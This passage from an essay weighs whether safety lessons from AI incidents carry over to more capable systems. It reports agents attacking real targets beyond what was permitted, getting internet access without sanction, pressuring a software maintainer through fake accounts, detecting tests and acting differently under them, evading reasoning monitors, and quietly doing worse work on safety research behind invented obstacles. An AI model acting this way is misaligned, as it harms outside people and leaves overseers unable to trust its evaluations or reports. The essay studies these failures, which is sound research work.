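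After the attack, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs, and spent more on monitoring its models' reasoning. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It also promised stricter isolation and less internet access. On September 20 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had again gained limited internet access. It resumed on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

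The September incident suggests that the first round of changes was not enough, though OpenAI did at least stop for eleven days. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay hopes that better tools for reading a model's internal workings will catch faults before they become fatal. Another replies that the company would carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would catch up. The eleven-day stop is mild evidence against that prediction, but repairing a deep fault might take far longer.

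How much people learn from a failure also depends on whether anyone records it and looks for the cause. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log all of them and investigate the worst, preferably with outside researchers, to find out what drove the behaviour and how training produced it.

### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

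In the same month, agents misbehaved during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and found that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

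In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, based on a replay of the scenario. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real and unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would likewise understand human values perfectly well and still not act on them.

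Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their training may have made them better behaved, or they may have behaved well because they suspected a test. The overall rate of attacks can't distinguish these explanations, as a made-up example shows.

| | Older model | Newer model that behaves better | Newer model that recognises tests |
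|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs in which it suspects a test | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Attacks when it suspects a test | – | 10% | 0% |
| Attacks when it does not | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Attacks overall | 50% | 10% | 10% |

Both newer models attack in 10 per cent of tests. In real use, where neither would have reason to suspect a test, one would attack 10 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Researchers could compare runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. More convincing tests would also help.

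Suspicion of being tested could also make a model attack more often, if it thought the target was imaginary and nobody would get hurt. It would then behave worse in tests than in real use. This seems a poor explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour, since telling it the target was real made no difference.

Anthropic has also reviewed several incidents in which Claude misbehaved after being told to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulated replay of one incident involving Mythos 5, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at what the company calls "concerning rates".

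The same difficulty affects the most impressive repair of the year. OpenAI built a test based on the July attack. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it attacks anything beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra, the next generation, never did. If that result reflects how Astra behaves outside tests, OpenAI learned from one survivable failure how to remove a dangerous habit within months.

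But Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Since Astra writes out less of its reasoning, it may suspect a test more often than it mentions one. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this made its tests of Astra less informative. OpenAI also found that models like Astra could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. The company still judged Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

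### Worse work on safety research

Marks and Christiano both count on AI to help with safety research before it becomes powerful enough to be catastrophic. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported a problem with this. OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research into making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16 per cent under the capabilities framing.

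At those rates, a team would need 60 per cent more attempts to do the same amount of safety work, and it would first have to notice the shortfall, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts, but the fault was that it did worse work without saying so. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

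GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no such gap, so tests of the older model would not have revealed the problem. This is the best match in the 2026 record for Yudkowsky's claim that some faults appear only at higher levels of ability. But Astra was also trained differently. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so Astra's greater ability may not have been responsible.

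Other researchers had already looked for this kind of fault. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of how models might behave if AI companies used them for safety work. The institute found no confirmed sabotage by four earlier models, although two Claude models often refused to take part. So researchers had foreseen the general problem and started to build tests for it before it appeared, which supports Christiano. They did not prevent it, but OpenAI discovered it while people could still study the model and change its training.

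### Evidence that would favour each side

Specific predictions that come true would support Christiano and Marks. "AI agents will cheat" is too vague to prove much, but a correct forecast that the next model will do worse work on safety research, and by roughly how much, would be good evidence that lessons transfer. Their case would also be stronger if new faults first appeared at low rates. If three successive models misbehaved in 1, 3 and 9 per cent of tests, developers could see that the fourth might do so in about 27 per cent. If the first three never misbehaved and the fourth did so in 27 per cent, the earlier tests would have given no warning, as Yudkowsky expects.

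Repairs that hold in the next generation are also evidence of high transfer. Suppose a repair has an 80 per cent chance of holding if transfer is high and a 40 per cent chance if it is low. Each repair that holds doubles the odds that transfer is high, and each one that fails divides them by three. Starting from even odds, four repairs that held and one that failed would make high transfer about 84 per cent likely.

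Now suppose that the next model has an 80 per cent chance of recognising the test, and that it always passes when it does. The chance of a pass becomes 96 per cent if transfer is high and 88 per cent if it is low, so a pass raises the odds by only about 9 per cent. A failure still cuts them to a third. As models get better at recognising tests, good results, unlike bad ones, therefore lose most of their value as evidence.

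Even a long record of successful repairs might not persuade Yudkowsky, because his claim is about the step to a system that could win a conflict with humanity. He can accept that most lessons transfer between systems too weak to win one. Christiano sees that step as one more small increase in ability, so for him a good record up to that point is a reason for confidence about it. The most useful experiments would convince a model that it had a real opportunity to seize power, when in fact its developers could still stop it. Developers can run such experiments only while they can still deceive the model.
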